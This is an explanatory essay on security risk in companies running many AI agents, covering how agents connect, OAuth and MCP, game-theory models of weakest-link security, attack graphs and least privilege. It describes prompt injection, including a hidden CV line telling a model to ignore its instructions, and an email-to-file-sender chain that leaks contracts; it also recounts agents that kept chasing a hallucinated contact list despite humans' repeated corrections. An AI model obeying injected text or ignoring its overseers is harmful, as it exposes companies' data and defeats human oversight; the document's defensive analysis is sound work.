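# Weakest-link risk in companies that run many AI agents

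## How a company's agents are connected, and where weak ones come from

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as reading mail, changing a database or issuing a refund. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, sort support tickets and manage calendars. A company with one agent usually adds more. According to the Gradient Institute's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a study for the Australian government, there are few barriers to adding agents, and they will almost certainly interact, either because someone has told them to or because they happen to work in the same systems. A company's fleet is all the agents working in it, including those its IT department doesn't know about.

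An agent runs in a loop. Its program sends the model a task and a list of tools, and the model returns a tool request, such as a search of a mailbox for unpaid invoices. The program runs the search and adds the result to the text it sends the model in the next round. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is finished. The text that steers an agent therefore comes partly from its owner and partly from the mail, web pages and files it has opened. The program's accounts and permissions limit what the agent can do.

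An agent is compromised when an attacker controls, or reliably steers, what it does or reports. This can happen without anyone breaking into a computer, because text placed where the agent will read it may be enough. The agent's reach, which engineers also call its blast radius, is everything the attacker can then get to, directly or through other agents.

### Five kinds of connection

The simplest connection is a message, which is text that one agent writes and another receives as input. For example, a support agent might tell a billing agent that a customer has paid twice. In *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that when an agent translates or summarises information, the record of where it came from can be lost. The receiving agent may need that record to judge whether to act.

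An orchestrator is an agent that splits up a task and gives each part, along with the authority to do it, to a sub-agent, which does the work and reports back. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, built its research tool this way, with a lead agent that sends specialised sub-agents to work in parallel. Companies can save money by using cheaper, less capable models for some of the agents. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported on a setup in which the strong model Fable 5 plans and the cheaper Sonnet 5 does the work. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, the pair reached 96 percent of Fable 5's performance at 46 percent of the cost. A company may therefore choose to run agents of very different quality, though a less capable model is not necessarily less secure.

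Shared files and memory connect agents that may never address each other. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that used a shared database to reproduce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Shared storage can also spread mistakes. The Gradient Institute recounts a public experiment in which one agent hallucinated a contact list and asked a second agent to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as proof that a real list had been corrupted and devoted all their efforts to recovering it, even though humans repeatedly told them the list had never existed. No attacker was involved, but one with write access to the same folder could have spread false information the same way.

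Agents can also share credentials, the secret keys or tokens a program uses to prove its identity to a service. If five agents use one key to the customer database, an attacker who steals it from the least secure agent can do anything in the database that any of the five can, and the database's logs will not show which agent it was stolen from. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other national cyber agencies, lists sharing keys among the practices that make them easy to steal, along with never changing them and storing them badly.

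Finally, many agents may depend on the same plugin or integration service. A plugin is an add-on that gives an agent new tools or instructions. An integration service is an outside product that links a company's applications and often has access to several of them. If twenty agents look up customers through the same plugin, an attacker who controls the plugin can reach all twenty, even if the agents are not otherwise connected.

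### OAuth grants, MCP servers and prompt injection

Three pieces of machinery turn up again and again in accounts of how attackers use these connections.

An OAuth grant is a user's permission for one application to act in another. OAuth is the standard behind the familiar window in which a new app asks for access to an existing account. Say an employee wants a scheduling assistant to manage a work calendar:

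1. The assistant sends the employee to the calendar's provider, for example Google.
2. The provider shows what the assistant is asking for, such as permission to read and change events.
3. The employee clicks "Allow".
4. The provider issues a token, a string of characters that stands for this permission, and the assistant stores it.
5. From then on the assistant presents the token with each request.

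The assistant uses a token, so it never learns the employee's password. The token works even while the employee is asleep or on holiday, until it expires or someone revokes it. Anyone who steals it can generally use it too. In many companies, no one else has to approve the connection. *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026), a trade-press article from The Hacker News, explains that an employee can connect an assistant with a click if the company's settings let staff approve outside apps.

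An MCP server is a program that offers a system's functions to agents in a standard form. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, and its makers compare it to a USB-C port, which lets many devices use the same kind of plug. One of their examples is a company chatbot that answers questions from several databases. When the chatbot connects to an MCP server, the server sends back a list of its tools with a description of each. The model picks a tool based on its description, the chatbot sends the request, and the server carries it out and returns the result. Booth, Fisher and colleagues note in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, that MCP relies on OAuth as its main way of authorising agents. One connection therefore often involves both MCP and OAuth.

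An MCP server can influence a model's behavior because its tool descriptions and results both become part of the model's input. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that a tool can send arbitrary instructions back to the model, and that models choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often.

Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads, which the agent then treats as an instruction. In the standard example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate adds a line, invisible to human readers, instructing the model to ignore its other instructions and approve the CV for interview. The model may then follow the candidate's instruction instead of only assessing the CV.

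The example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which also explains why prompt injection is so hard to eliminate. In SQL injection, an older attack on websites, someone types a database command into a form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this completely because a database can enforce a separation between commands and data. A language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by marking some of the text as data or training the model to give its owner's instructions priority. David C doubts that such measures will ever bring the odds to zero, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a trusted helper that an outsider can trick into misusing its powers.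 If that is right, every agent that reads outside text carries some risk, however carefully its owner has set it up.

### Three sources of weak agents

Some agents carry far more risk than that. They become weak links in three main ways, and in each the company doesn't know something different.

An unapproved agent, often called a shadow agent, is one that staff set up or connected without review by IT or security, so the people responsible for security do not know it is there. Ward (2026), in *How can IT leaders tackle shadow agentic AI threats*, argues that agents are a worse problem than other unapproved software because they can act, querying databases and changing live records with no human watching. Besides clicking "Allow", The Hacker News describes staff who save a work password in an agent's browser, so that the agent's visits look like the employee's own, or who create a long-lived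 access key for it. Others install an agent such as OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, on a laptop, where it can reach whatever the laptop can. The article promotes a product approach and does not measure how often any of this happens, but it is still useful as a description of what the products allow. Shadow agents also miss every later check, because nobody can update, restrict or switch off an agent that is not on any list.

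A company that installs an unvetted plugin knows the agent but not everything inside it, because part of the agent's code or instructions comes from strangers. The code may run with the agent's permissions, and the instructions go straight into the text that steers the model. The six agencies describe publishers who give a malicious tool nearly the same name as a legitimate one, and tools that load new packages while running, so a review in March may not cover what runs in June. They also describe a hypothetical but plausible scenario in which a company adds an outside scheduling component to the agent that sorts its support tickets, without reviewing the component's permissions. An attacker compromises the component. Because the agent checks permissions only at start-up, the attacker can use account functions that should need fresh approval each time, and then move on to neighbouring agents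 that handle billing and refunds.

A loosely configured agent is one the company knows about, running the code it expects, but with settings that give it more permissions than its peers have. Two departments may run the same email assistant, one allowed to read a single mailbox and the other to write to any inbox in the company. The agencies use that second setting as an example of excessive permission, along with a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it only needs those of the person asking. Carelessness and convenience explain part of this, but it is also hard to decide what an agent should be allowed to do. Security engineers follow the rule of least privilege, which gives each program only the permissions its task needs. They can list those permissions in advance for a payroll program. Booth and colleagues ask how to apply the rule to an agent when nobody can fully predict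 which actions its tasks will require, and they leave the question open for comment. An administrator who cannot tell what an agent will need is tempted to grant too much.

One agent can have all three faults. An assistant that an employee installs privately may well come with a stranger's plugin and full access to the disk. The faults are still worth separating because each requires different work: searching for unlisted agents, inspecting what the listed ones contain, and comparing their settings.

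### Two agents that are harmless apart

A company cannot deal with all this just by testing its agents one at a time and repairing those that fail, as a small example shows.

Suppose a sales department runs two agents. The first reads mail from customers and writes a summary of each message into a shared folder. It has no other tools, so it cannot open the company's documents or send anything. The second reads the folder, finds the documents the summaries call for and sends them out. Only staff and internal agents can write to the folder, so no outsider can message the second agent directly.

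A tester attacks the mail reader alone and finds that a stranger can get an odd sentence into a summary, which looks like a nuisance at worst. The file sender, tested on the kind of requests sales staff write, sends the right files, so both agents pass. Then a stranger emails to ask for another customer's contracts. The mail reader includes the request in its summary, as it is meant to. The file sender finds the request in a folder it has good reason to trust and sends the contracts.

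Each test covered what one agent does with its own inputs. The harm depended on the first agent's input reaching the second agent's tools, which neither test covered. David C passes on a rule of thumb that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. The mail reader follows this rule, but the file sender breaks it in a way that is easy to miss, because the stranger's words reach it through the mail reader.

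A stricter version of the second test, which assumed that anything in the folder might be hostile, would have failed the file sender and caught this case. But an agent that treats everything from other agents as hostile is not much use for working with them, and if David C is right about confusable deputies, no amount of testing will show that a model always distinguishes a planted request from a real one. The company can instead test the connections themselves. A fleet of 50 agents has 50 × 49 = 2,450 ordered pairs in which one could pass something to another, not counting longer chains. Most of those pairs will have no connection, so the real number of tests is smaller. But the company needs a map of its connections to know which tests to run, and unapproved agents are missing from that map.

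The Gradient Institute's *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) states that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) similarly warns that harmless quirks in single agents might compound into failures of the whole system. Yet buyers mostly get evidence about single agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* names only two multi-agent tests in system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models.

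Connections between agents can also reduce risk, since a second agent can check the first. Yang and colleagues stress that the same architecture may raise or lower risk depending on the models, the roles and what is being protected. They also caution against blaming connections for every failure in a group, and propose testing whether the failure persists when the connection is removed. In the sales department, it disappears. If the mail reader had been able to send files itself, the stranger could have got the contracts without a second agent, and the failure would have come from the mail reader alone.

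### The weakest-link claim

The danger from a weak agent depends on whether an attacker can compromise it and then get from it to something valuable. Security people often say that a connected system is only as secure as its least secure part. This weakest-link claim does not separate the two conditions, and it implies that a company gains little by securing 49 agents well if the fiftieth is careless. The six agencies warn that when one agent trusts another completely, an attacker who compromises the trusted agent can harm the one that relies on it, and further agents too. A badly secured agent that holds nothing of value and that no other agent trusts may do the company very little harm.

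Several kinds of evidence bear on the claim. Theory provides models of when the weakest part decides the outcome for all, and methods for computing what one compromised agent can reach, but the answers depend on how accurate the assumptions and the map of connections are. In controlled experiments, researchers plant an error or an attacker in one agent and measure what happens to the others. This can establish cause and effect, but only in fleets the researchers connected themselves. Surveys and scans indicate roughly how common weak agents are in real companies, but not whether anyone has exploited them. Incident reports, such as those on the breach at the cloud company Vercel, trace what attackers did in practice, but they cover only attacks that someone noticed and made public. Tests of defences can show that an attack was spreading through a particular connection, because cutting that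 connection stops the spread. The other kinds of evidence often lack this.

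## Theory: when the weakest part decides the security of the whole

### The chance that at least one agent is compromised

Suppose a company runs n agents, and attackers compromise each one in a given year with probability p, independently of the others. All n agents stay safe with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that attackers compromise at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 50 agents and p = 0.5%, that chance is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or 22%. If one of the 50 has a 20% chance of compromise instead, the overall chance rises to 1 − (0.995⁴⁹ × 0.8), or 37%.

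The careless agent adds almost as much risk as the other 49 put together. Bringing it up to the standard of its peers lowers the chance of at least one compromise a year from 37% to 22%, while halving the risk of all the others lowers it only to 29%. Fixing the worst agent first is therefore good advice here. Under the weakest-link claim, a fleet is exactly as secure as its least secure agent, so the chance would be 20% however many other agents there were. It is 37% because well-secured agents sometimes fail too. A company with 200 agents at 0.5% each, and no weak one among them, has a 63% chance of at least one compromise a year.

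The formula assumes that agents are compromised independently, but in real fleets many agents run on the same model or use the same plugin. Suppose the only risk to the 50 agents is a shared plugin that attackers have a 0.5% chance of compromising each year. The chance that at least one agent is compromised is then 0.5% instead of 22%, but any compromise affects all 50. The average number of compromised agents per year is 0.25 in both cases. Assuming independence therefore overstates the chance of any compromise and understates the chance that many agents are compromised together. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments*, note that uniform software lets attackers repeat one attack with little extra effort, and they advise managers not to treat backup and failover systems as independent of each other. Using a variety of software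 helps less than one might hope, since some malware carries attacks for several systems.

A compromised agent also doesn't always lead to a loss. Suppose the careless agent, with its 20% yearly chance of compromise, has so little access that an attacker who controls it reaches the customer database one time in a hundred. It then adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly risk of losing the database. A well-kept agent with a 0.5% yearly chance of compromise adds 0.5 points if it holds the database's master key, so it is the bigger danger. Estimating how likely a compromised agent is to cause a loss requires tracing what each agent can reach, which is a separate problem.

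### Varian's three cases

The arithmetic takes each agent's risk as given, but in a company somebody chooses it. A department decides how many hours to spend checking its agents' settings, and its choice depends on what it expects other departments to do. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, studied such choices for computer systems that depend on several people's work. He distinguishes three cases, which he illustrates with a city's defences:

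- **Total effort.** The strength of a wall depends on the sum of the builders' work.
- **Weakest link.** The wall varies in height, and the enemy comes over at the lowest point, so the minimum counts.
- **Best shot.** There are several walls, and only the highest matters, so the maximum counts.

In the model, each party i puts in effort xᵢ at a cost of cᵢ per unit and gains vᵢ if the system works. The system works with probability P(F), where F is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of the efforts. Each extra unit of F raises P by less than the one before. Party i's payoff is P(F)vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ. Varian looks for Nash equilibria, which are combinations of efforts in which no party would gain by changing only its own.

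Suppose that, on its own, the support department would spend ten hours a month on security and the sales department would spend four. In the total-effort case, support spends ten hours and sales spends none. Sales free rides because it doesn't value security enough to add an eleventh hour. Ten hours is also too few for the two departments together, because support ignores the benefit to sales. The work can also fall to the wrong department, if sales could do it with less effort but cares less about the result. Varian finds the same equilibrium in the best-shot case.

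In the weakest-link case, by contrast, neither department gains by doing more than the other. Any equal effort from zero to four hours is an equilibrium. Four hours is the best of these for both departments, and the department with less to gain relative to its costs sets that upper limit. Zero is also an equilibrium because either department's hours are wasted if the other does nothing.

Adding parties makes the weakest-link problem worse when their costs differ. With more parties, it is more likely that one can provide security cheaply, which helps in the total-effort case, and that one finds it very expensive, which hurts in the weakest-link case. If all parties are identical, the best equilibrium in the weakest-link case is also the best outcome for the group, whatever its size. Having many departments therefore causes trouble here only if they are also unequal or fail to coordinate.

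Different parts of an agent fleet resemble each case. A shared database key is a weakest-link case, since one careless agent is enough to expose it. Reviewing the code of a common plugin is closer to total effort, since each hour of review by any department may uncover another flaw. Stopping a suspicious payment is a best-shot case if several separate checks can each block it, because only one of them has to work. Varian says that many systems are mixtures of these cases.

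Varian also proposes different remedies for the two cases. In the total-effort case, he would charge whoever can reduce the risk at the lowest cost for the losses of the others. This does not work in general for a weakest link, because everybody has to make an effort. He proposes a negligence rule for that case, under which everyone must meet a standard of care and anyone who falls short pays for the others' losses after a failure. A company could do something similar by writing down minimum settings for every agent that holds the shared key. Departments would then know what level of effort to expect of each other, which makes it less likely that they all settle on zero.

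Varian mostly treats failure as a random event, but an attacker chooses where to strike. *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2017) models an attacker who faces a mixture of networks and wants to break at least one. Breaking a weakest-link network takes one successful attack, while breaking a best-shot network takes a successful attack on every target in it. In every equilibrium, the attacker goes after at most one network and, if it is a weakest-link network, strikes a single target picked at random. The defender does not know where the attacker will strike, so it has to consider every target.

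This result depends on the assumption that whoever commits more force to a target always wins it. Kovenock and Roberson contrast it with earlier work by Clark and Konrad, who let luck play a larger part and found that the attacker should try every target. In a laboratory experiment, attackers struck a single target more than 80% of the time when the greater force always won. When luck played a larger part, they struck a single target almost 45% of the time and every target less than 30% of the time, so people follow the theory only loosely. Prompt injection works on some attempts and fails on others, and an attempt can be as simple as sending an email, so the version with luck is probably the better guide to attacks on agents. That would mean that attackers try many agents and do not have to know beforehand which is weakest.

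### Why a department may not protect its own agents

In Varian's model everyone shares one outcome, but departments usually have losses of their own, which can come from their own agents or from someone else's. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) models this situation, with airlines as the main example. An airline can screen every bag its own passengers check in and still lose a plane to a bag transferred from an airline that does not. The bomb got onto Pan Am flight 103 this way in 1988. Someone checked it in at Malta, and it travelled through Frankfurt to London without being inspected at either airport.

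In the model, L is the loss if an attack succeeds and c is the cost of a control. An unprotected department has probability p of suffering a loss that starts with its own agents, and probability q of suffering one that comes from unprotected neighbours. The control removes the first risk but does not reduce the second. A department can suffer the loss only once.

If the neighbours are protected, a department expects to lose pL without the control and nothing with it, so the control is worth pL. If the neighbours are unprotected, the department expects to lose pL + (1 − p)qL without the control and qL with it. The control is then worth only p(1 − q)L, because the department may suffer the same loss anyway.

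Imagine six departments that have each set up their own agents, which read one another's files. For each department p is 0.1, L is $1,000,000 and the control costs $80,000 a year. Let q be 0.4 if none of the neighbours is protected. For identical computers, Kunreuther and Heal require q to be no larger than p, so 0.4 is too high for a single neighbour. It is about right for five neighbours together, if each has a 10% risk and always passes a compromise on, since 1 − 0.9⁵ is 41%. One department's expected cost per year is then:

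| | All neighbours buy the control | No neighbour buys it |
|---|---|---|
| **Department buys it** | $80,000 | $480,000 |
| **Department does not** | $100,000 | $460,000 |

If the other departments buy the control, buying it saves a department $100,000 in expected losses, which is more than its price. If they don't, buying it saves only $60,000, which is less than its price. So there are two equilibria, one in which everyone buys and one in which nobody does. In the second, each department has an expected cost of $460,000, compared with $80,000 if everyone bought, but no department has a financial reason to go first because buying alone would raise its own expected cost by $20,000.

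At $80,000, each department is willing to pay for the control as long as it can count on the others to do the same. This is a much easier problem to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, which the departments would face if the control cost, say, $120,000. Each would then do better without the control whatever the others did, even though all six would be better off if they all had it.

Persuading some of them may be enough. With the more exact figure of 10% per neighbour, the control is worth $81,000 to a department with two unprotected neighbours and $72,900 to one with three. So once three of the six have bought it, each of the other three has only two unprotected neighbours and will want it too. In a follow-up paper, also called *Interdependent Security*, Heal and Kunreuther call the smallest group that can tip everybody else the minimum critical coalition, and show that there is no cheaper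 way to move the system from the bad equilibrium to the good one.

The control is harder to justify in a large fleet. With 49 unprotected neighbours at 10% each, it is worth about $570 a year, and its value falls towards zero as the number of neighbours grows. Airlines are better off in this respect because a bomb explodes only once. With more airlines, it is less likely to end up on any particular one, and the expected harm from all the others tends towards at most 63% of L. A poisoned file that the whole fleet reads is more like a computer virus, which can hit everybody.

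This result depends on the assumption that a department's control does nothing to stop compromises that arrive from its neighbours. Kunreuther and Heal justify this for computers on the grounds that they trust their internal network. Agents can make the same mistake, as the sales department's file-sending agent did when it trusted whatever was in the shared folder. The result changes if agents trust each other less. If each unprotected neighbour passed on a compromise with a probability of 1% a year instead of 10%, the control would be worth about $95,000 to a department even if no one else bought it, and each department would buy it without persuasion. Restricting what agents accept from one another therefore slows the spread of an attack and gives departments a reason to secure their own agents.

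A company also has an advantage over a group of airlines because it bears all six losses itself. Protecting everyone costs it $480,000 a year, and protecting no one costs it an expected $2.76 million, so management can order the control. Or it could charge any department without the control a little over $20,000. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that the airlines' association could have its members refuse bags from airlines that don't screen, and the equivalent here would be for approved agents to refuse connections from unapproved ones. But orders and charges only work on agents that management knows about, and between companies there is often nobody to give the order. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) builds on the same mechanism to derive a theorem about underinvestment in the security of AI agents in finance.

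### Protecting, insuring or waiting

Money spent on preventing attacks can't also be spent on limiting their damage. Grossklags and colleagues distinguish protection, which makes a successful attack less likely, from self-insurance, which reduces the loss if one succeeds. Their example of self-insurance is a backup. For agents, a daily cap on refunds would be another. The benefit a department gets from protection depends on how well the other departments protect themselves, but its self-insurance works regardless of what they do.

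When security depends on the weakest link, the option to self-insure can undermine protection altogether. Suppose each department has an expected loss of $100,000, full protection costs $60,000 and full self-insurance costs $80,000. The best outcome is for everyone to protect fully and pay $60,000 each. But if one department protects only to level e, between 0 and 1, the others gain nothing by going above e. If they match it, each has an expected cost of $100,000 − $40,000e. When e is below one half, that is more than $80,000, so the others do better to drop protection and self-insure. Grossklags and colleagues conclude that in a large group, even a slight chance that one member will defect is enough for protection to collapse. If each of 50 departments independently has a 1% chance of defecting, there is a 39% chance that at least one will.

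This arguably needs a correction before it is applied to agents, because backups can restore what an attacker has deleted or altered but cannot undo the theft of a customer list. Self-insurance is therefore a real alternative for an agent that changes records, but it covers much less for one that reads secrets.

Grossklags and colleagues also describe a "weakest target" game, in which the attacker hits only the least protected machine. A spammer who can use anyone's computer behaves this way. The cheapest arrangement for the group is to leave one machine open, preferably a decoy with nothing on it, and protect the rest slightly better. In a fleet of agents, this works only if an attacker who takes the decoy cannot reach the other agents from it. Otherwise the fleet is back in a weakest-link game, with the decoy as its weakest link.

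Another option is to hold some money back, see which link is attacked, and repair that one. In *The Iterated Weakest Link*, Böhme and Moore consider a defender who is unsure which link is weakest and an attacker who repeatedly targets the weakest one. Waiting can be cheaper for this defender, because guarding every link in advance means paying for many defences that no attacker would have tested. One of their cases is the British banks' switch to chip-and-PIN payment cards. The banks correctly identified face-to-face fraud as the weakest link, and this fraud fell after the change, but they did not foresee how quickly criminals would adapt. Fraudsters went on cloning British cards and withdrew the money at foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection.

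A recent model supports the same conclusion for cheap attacks. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), the defender can invest in preventing compromises or in responding to them faster. When attacks cost the attacker very little, the best plan spends all the additional money on response. At twice that cost, the best plan divides the money between the two, and when attacks are expensive enough, the existing defences already deter them. Prevention makes a compromise less likely to begin but does not shorten it, whereas faster response makes a long compromise less likely.

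Waiting to repair a link until it is attacked makes sense only if the company notices the first attack, can survive the damage, and finishes the repair before the next one. The company is unlikely to notice an attack on an unapproved agent, since nobody is watching it, and might not survive an attack on an agent with access to all the customer contracts.

### Hoepman's objection: good systems are not chains

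In *The Weakest Link Fallacy*, the computer scientist Jaap-Henk Hoepman argues that the popular saying about the weakest link is wrong, because engineers build properly designed systems with more strength than they need, not as chains. For example, a plane can land after losing an engine, and a bridge stays up when one screw breaks.

A burglar who picks the worst lock in a house still has to deal with the alarm, and an intruder who gets past a company's firewall still faces network monitoring and antivirus software on each computer. A defence can also be useful even if it doesn't stop an attack. Hoepman describes an electronic purse, a smart card that holds money. If a criminal breaks the card and raises its balance, the operator can see from the system's records that the spending doesn't add up, and blacklists the card. Shops' card readers then stop accepting it, so the loss is small even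 though the weakest link has failed.

A simple calculation supports Hoepman's argument. Suppose three parts each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another. If they form a chain, so that breaking any one lets an attacker in, the attacker succeeds 27% of the time. If they are layers, and the attacker has to get past all three, the attacker succeeds 0.1% of the time. In the sales department, a fixed rule that contracts may go only to addresses in that customer's own file would have stopped the theft, even with both agents fooled. A company that took the weakest-link claim literally might overlook such a rule because it would focus on making the mail reader impossible to fool.

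I find only part of the claim left standing after this, and the part is worth stating exactly.

Hoepman concedes that a house is as weak as its weakest lock combined with its alarm. A burglar with a choice of doors will look for the one where that combination is weakest. So the weakest part still decides the house's security, but that part is a whole route into the house rather than a single lock. In a fleet of agents, it is the attack path with the weakest combined defences, which may or may not include the least secure agent.

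Layers also have to fail independently. Suppose the three layers above are agents running on the same model, and that in 5% of cases one trick gets past all of them. The attacker's chance of success rises from 0.1% to about 5%, and adding a fourth agent of the same kind would hardly help. Layers must also stand between the weak agent and whatever is worth stealing. A firewall does little about an assistant that an employee has connected with an OAuth grant, because the assistant's requests arrive with a valid token. Hoepman is also talking about properly designed systems, whereas no one designed the place of an unapproved agent in the fleet.

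### When the claim holds

The weakest agent comes close to deciding the security of the whole fleet when an attacker who controls it can reach something valuable without defeating another independent defence. This can happen because the agent holds a powerful key or because other agents act on whatever it sends them. Yang and colleagues conclude similarly from their review of the field that security depends on what authority an attacker can still reach and whether the defences block the path to it. Some experiments have produced such conditions, and *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) concludes from its own experiments that a system's safety largely tracks the safety of its least safe model.

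Attackers also have to find the weak agent and think it worth attacking. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley observe that most internet users get through each year unharmed, although many of them have some glaring weakness. They argue that criminals who attack millions of people at once need to make a profit on average. A dog's name may occasionally get a criminal into its owner's bank account, but finding out the names of a million dogs costs more than the accounts would bring in. Such attackers face the combined defensive efforts of all users rather than the weakest link. A weak agent at an unremarkable company might be safe for the same reason.

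That protection is probably shrinking. Vauda's personal blog post *Failure got cheap* summarises a simple model by Carlini and colleagues (2025), in which the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and writing the attack. Language models reduce that cost, so programs with few users become worth attacking. An agent that one department configured for itself is one of the smallest such targets. The averaging argument never applied to attackers who had already chosen a particular company.

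The claim that the weakest part decides the security of the whole fails when the weak agent can't reach anything valuable, when independent layers of defense block the attack, or when the company can detect and reverse the damage in time. It also doesn't account for the danger of a shared plugin in a fleet where every agent meets the same decent standard, because there is no weakest agent to repair.

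## Theory: working out what one compromised agent can reach

The damage a weak agent can do to a company depends on what an attacker can reach from it. To work this out, engineers assume the attacker already controls the agent and ask what could happen next, so they don't have to predict how the attacker will get in. This is called assuming breach. In *Heat-ray*, a Microsoft study of one large organisation's network, Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) give the usual reason for it. However good the defences, some small fraction of machines will be compromised by insiders, by people who deceive the staff, or through ordinary software flaws.

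The reason is stronger for agents if prompt injection can never be ruled out. David C advises developers to judge its impact by the worst case, as if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

### Four lists, made again and again

Engineers start with the compromised agent and list four things:

1. what it can read, including any keys or tokens stored in the files it opens;
2. what it can write or change;
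3. which tools and outside services it can call;
4. which other agents it can ask for something, or which act on what it writes.

They then make the same four lists for everything an attacker could take over or steer from there, and repeat until a round adds nothing new. The agent's reach is everything they have collected by then.

For the sales department's mail reader, the first round adds a mailbox, a shared folder and, on the fourth list, the file sender that acts on the folder's contents. The second round adds every customer's contracts and the ability to send them out of the company.

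In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder asked in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" To answer this, one has to check whether O'Hara has access, then whether O'Hara can change the list of people who have access, then whether O'Hara can change who may change that list, and so on. Similarly, an agent that isn't allowed to open the payroll file can still reach it if it can edit the file's sharing settings or get an administrator's agent to edit them. Saltzer and Schroeder thought it was fairly easy to design a system whose permissions stay fixed, and that most of the difficulty came from letting running programs request changes. Companies now want their agents to be able to make such requests.

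### Lateral movement and attack graphs

In security, lateral movement means an attacker's progress from the first compromised system to others. According to *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), attackers do this by hijacking credentials or raising their privileges, and defenders can hardly decide which machine to quarantine without knowing who logs in where.

An attack graph maps the moves an attacker could make. In its simplest form, each point is something the attacker might control, such as a machine, an account or an agent, and an arrow from one point to another means that whoever controls the first can take over the second. An attack path is a chain of arrows.

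*Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs* (Singhal and Ou, 2011) describes an example network with a workstation, a file server and a database server. Three attack paths lead from the workstation to full control of the database server. Two go through different services on the file server, and the third goes straight to the database server. A company that closed both ways into the file server would have fixed two flaws but left the database server exposed. Singhal and Ou conclude that counting vulnerabilities is not enough to judge a network's security.

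The *Heat-ray* study applied the idea to 197,631 machines and 91,563 user accounts. When an employee logs in to a machine on such a network, the machine stores a ticket that lets it act on the employee's behalf, much as an agent stores an OAuth token. An attacker who controls the machine can use the ticket to take over every other machine where that employee has administrator rights. The attacker can then use the tickets of anyone who later logs in to those machines. Dunagan and colleagues sampled 1,000 machines at random and found that an attacker starting from any one of 981 of them could reach more than 1,000 others. They blamed many small decisions to grant extra rights, each reasonable locally, and a lack of tools to work out their combined effect.

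To remove connections, the researchers used a program that searched the graph for small sets of arrows whose removal would break up the most paths, then proposed changes in settings to remove them. The researchers accepted a change only if it met guidelines meant to let everybody keep doing their jobs. Over ten rounds they accepted 1,745 of 9,000 proposals. Some took administrator rights away from groups with thousands of members, and others restricted powerful administrators to logging in on their own desktops or laptops. The number of dangerous starting points fell from 981 to 41.

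Dunagan and colleagues also tried simpler rules, which rank each group or account by how powerful it is without looking at the paths that run through it:

| Changes made | Starting points, out of 1,000, that still reach over 1,000 machines |
|---|---|
| None | 981 |
| Restrict where powerful accounts log in | 776 |
| Remove powerful groups' administrator rights | 503 |
| Both of these rules | 240 |
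| Ten rounds of *Heat-ray* | 41 |

How dangerous an account was therefore depended heavily on its position in the network, which a rule about single accounts leaves out. The figures come from calculating paths through one organisation's real settings, and nobody attacked the network to confirm them.

*Thinking in Graphs* (2026) describes AI agents that test networks by attacking them and store what they find as a graph. In its example, ten findings reduce to a few attack paths. One path starts with a flaw rated only medium and leads in seven steps to administrator rights over the whole network. Two steps appear on more paths than any others, and securing both blocks more attacks than fixing any single entry-point flaw.

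### Least privilege and its limits

Taking away a permission deletes an arrow from an attack graph, which is one way to understand the rule of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder supported the rule mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that it reduces the number of ways privileged programs can interact, so there are fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege, and that it helps designers decide where to put firewalls. Another of their rules is to minimise any mechanism that many users share and depend on, because information may pass between users through it. A plugin that serves twenty agents is one such mechanism.

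*Bounded Agents* (2026) states formally what least privilege could guarantee when an orchestrator hands work to a sub-agent, which hands part of it to another. For the agent pᵢ at position i in the chain, the largest possible blast radius is

BR(pᵢ) = R(S(pᵢ)) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ βmax(pᵢ) − βused(pᵢ)}

S(pᵢ) is the agent's scope, the permissions it has received, and R(S(pᵢ)) is the set of resources it can reach with them. Each resource r has a damage score, blast(r), between 0 and 1. The agent has a damage budget, βmax, of which it has already used βused. If its budget is 0.5 and it has used 0.3, it can touch only resources in its scope that score 0.2 or less.

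If every agent in the chain passes on no more scope and budget than it has, each agent's blast radius lies within that of the agent before it. An attacker who compromises the third agent can then do only what the company allowed at that position.

This limits what the attacker can do with the sub-agent's own permissions. But a sub-agent also reports to its orchestrator, which has wider permissions and acts on what it reads. A false report could therefore cause damage outside the sub-agent's blast radius.

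### The confused deputy

The programmer Norm Hardy described this kind of failure in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code. Customers could choose the file where it wrote debugging notes. The compiler also kept usage statistics, so the company gave it permission to write in the directory that held the statistics file and the billing records. A customer chose the billing file for the debugging notes. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

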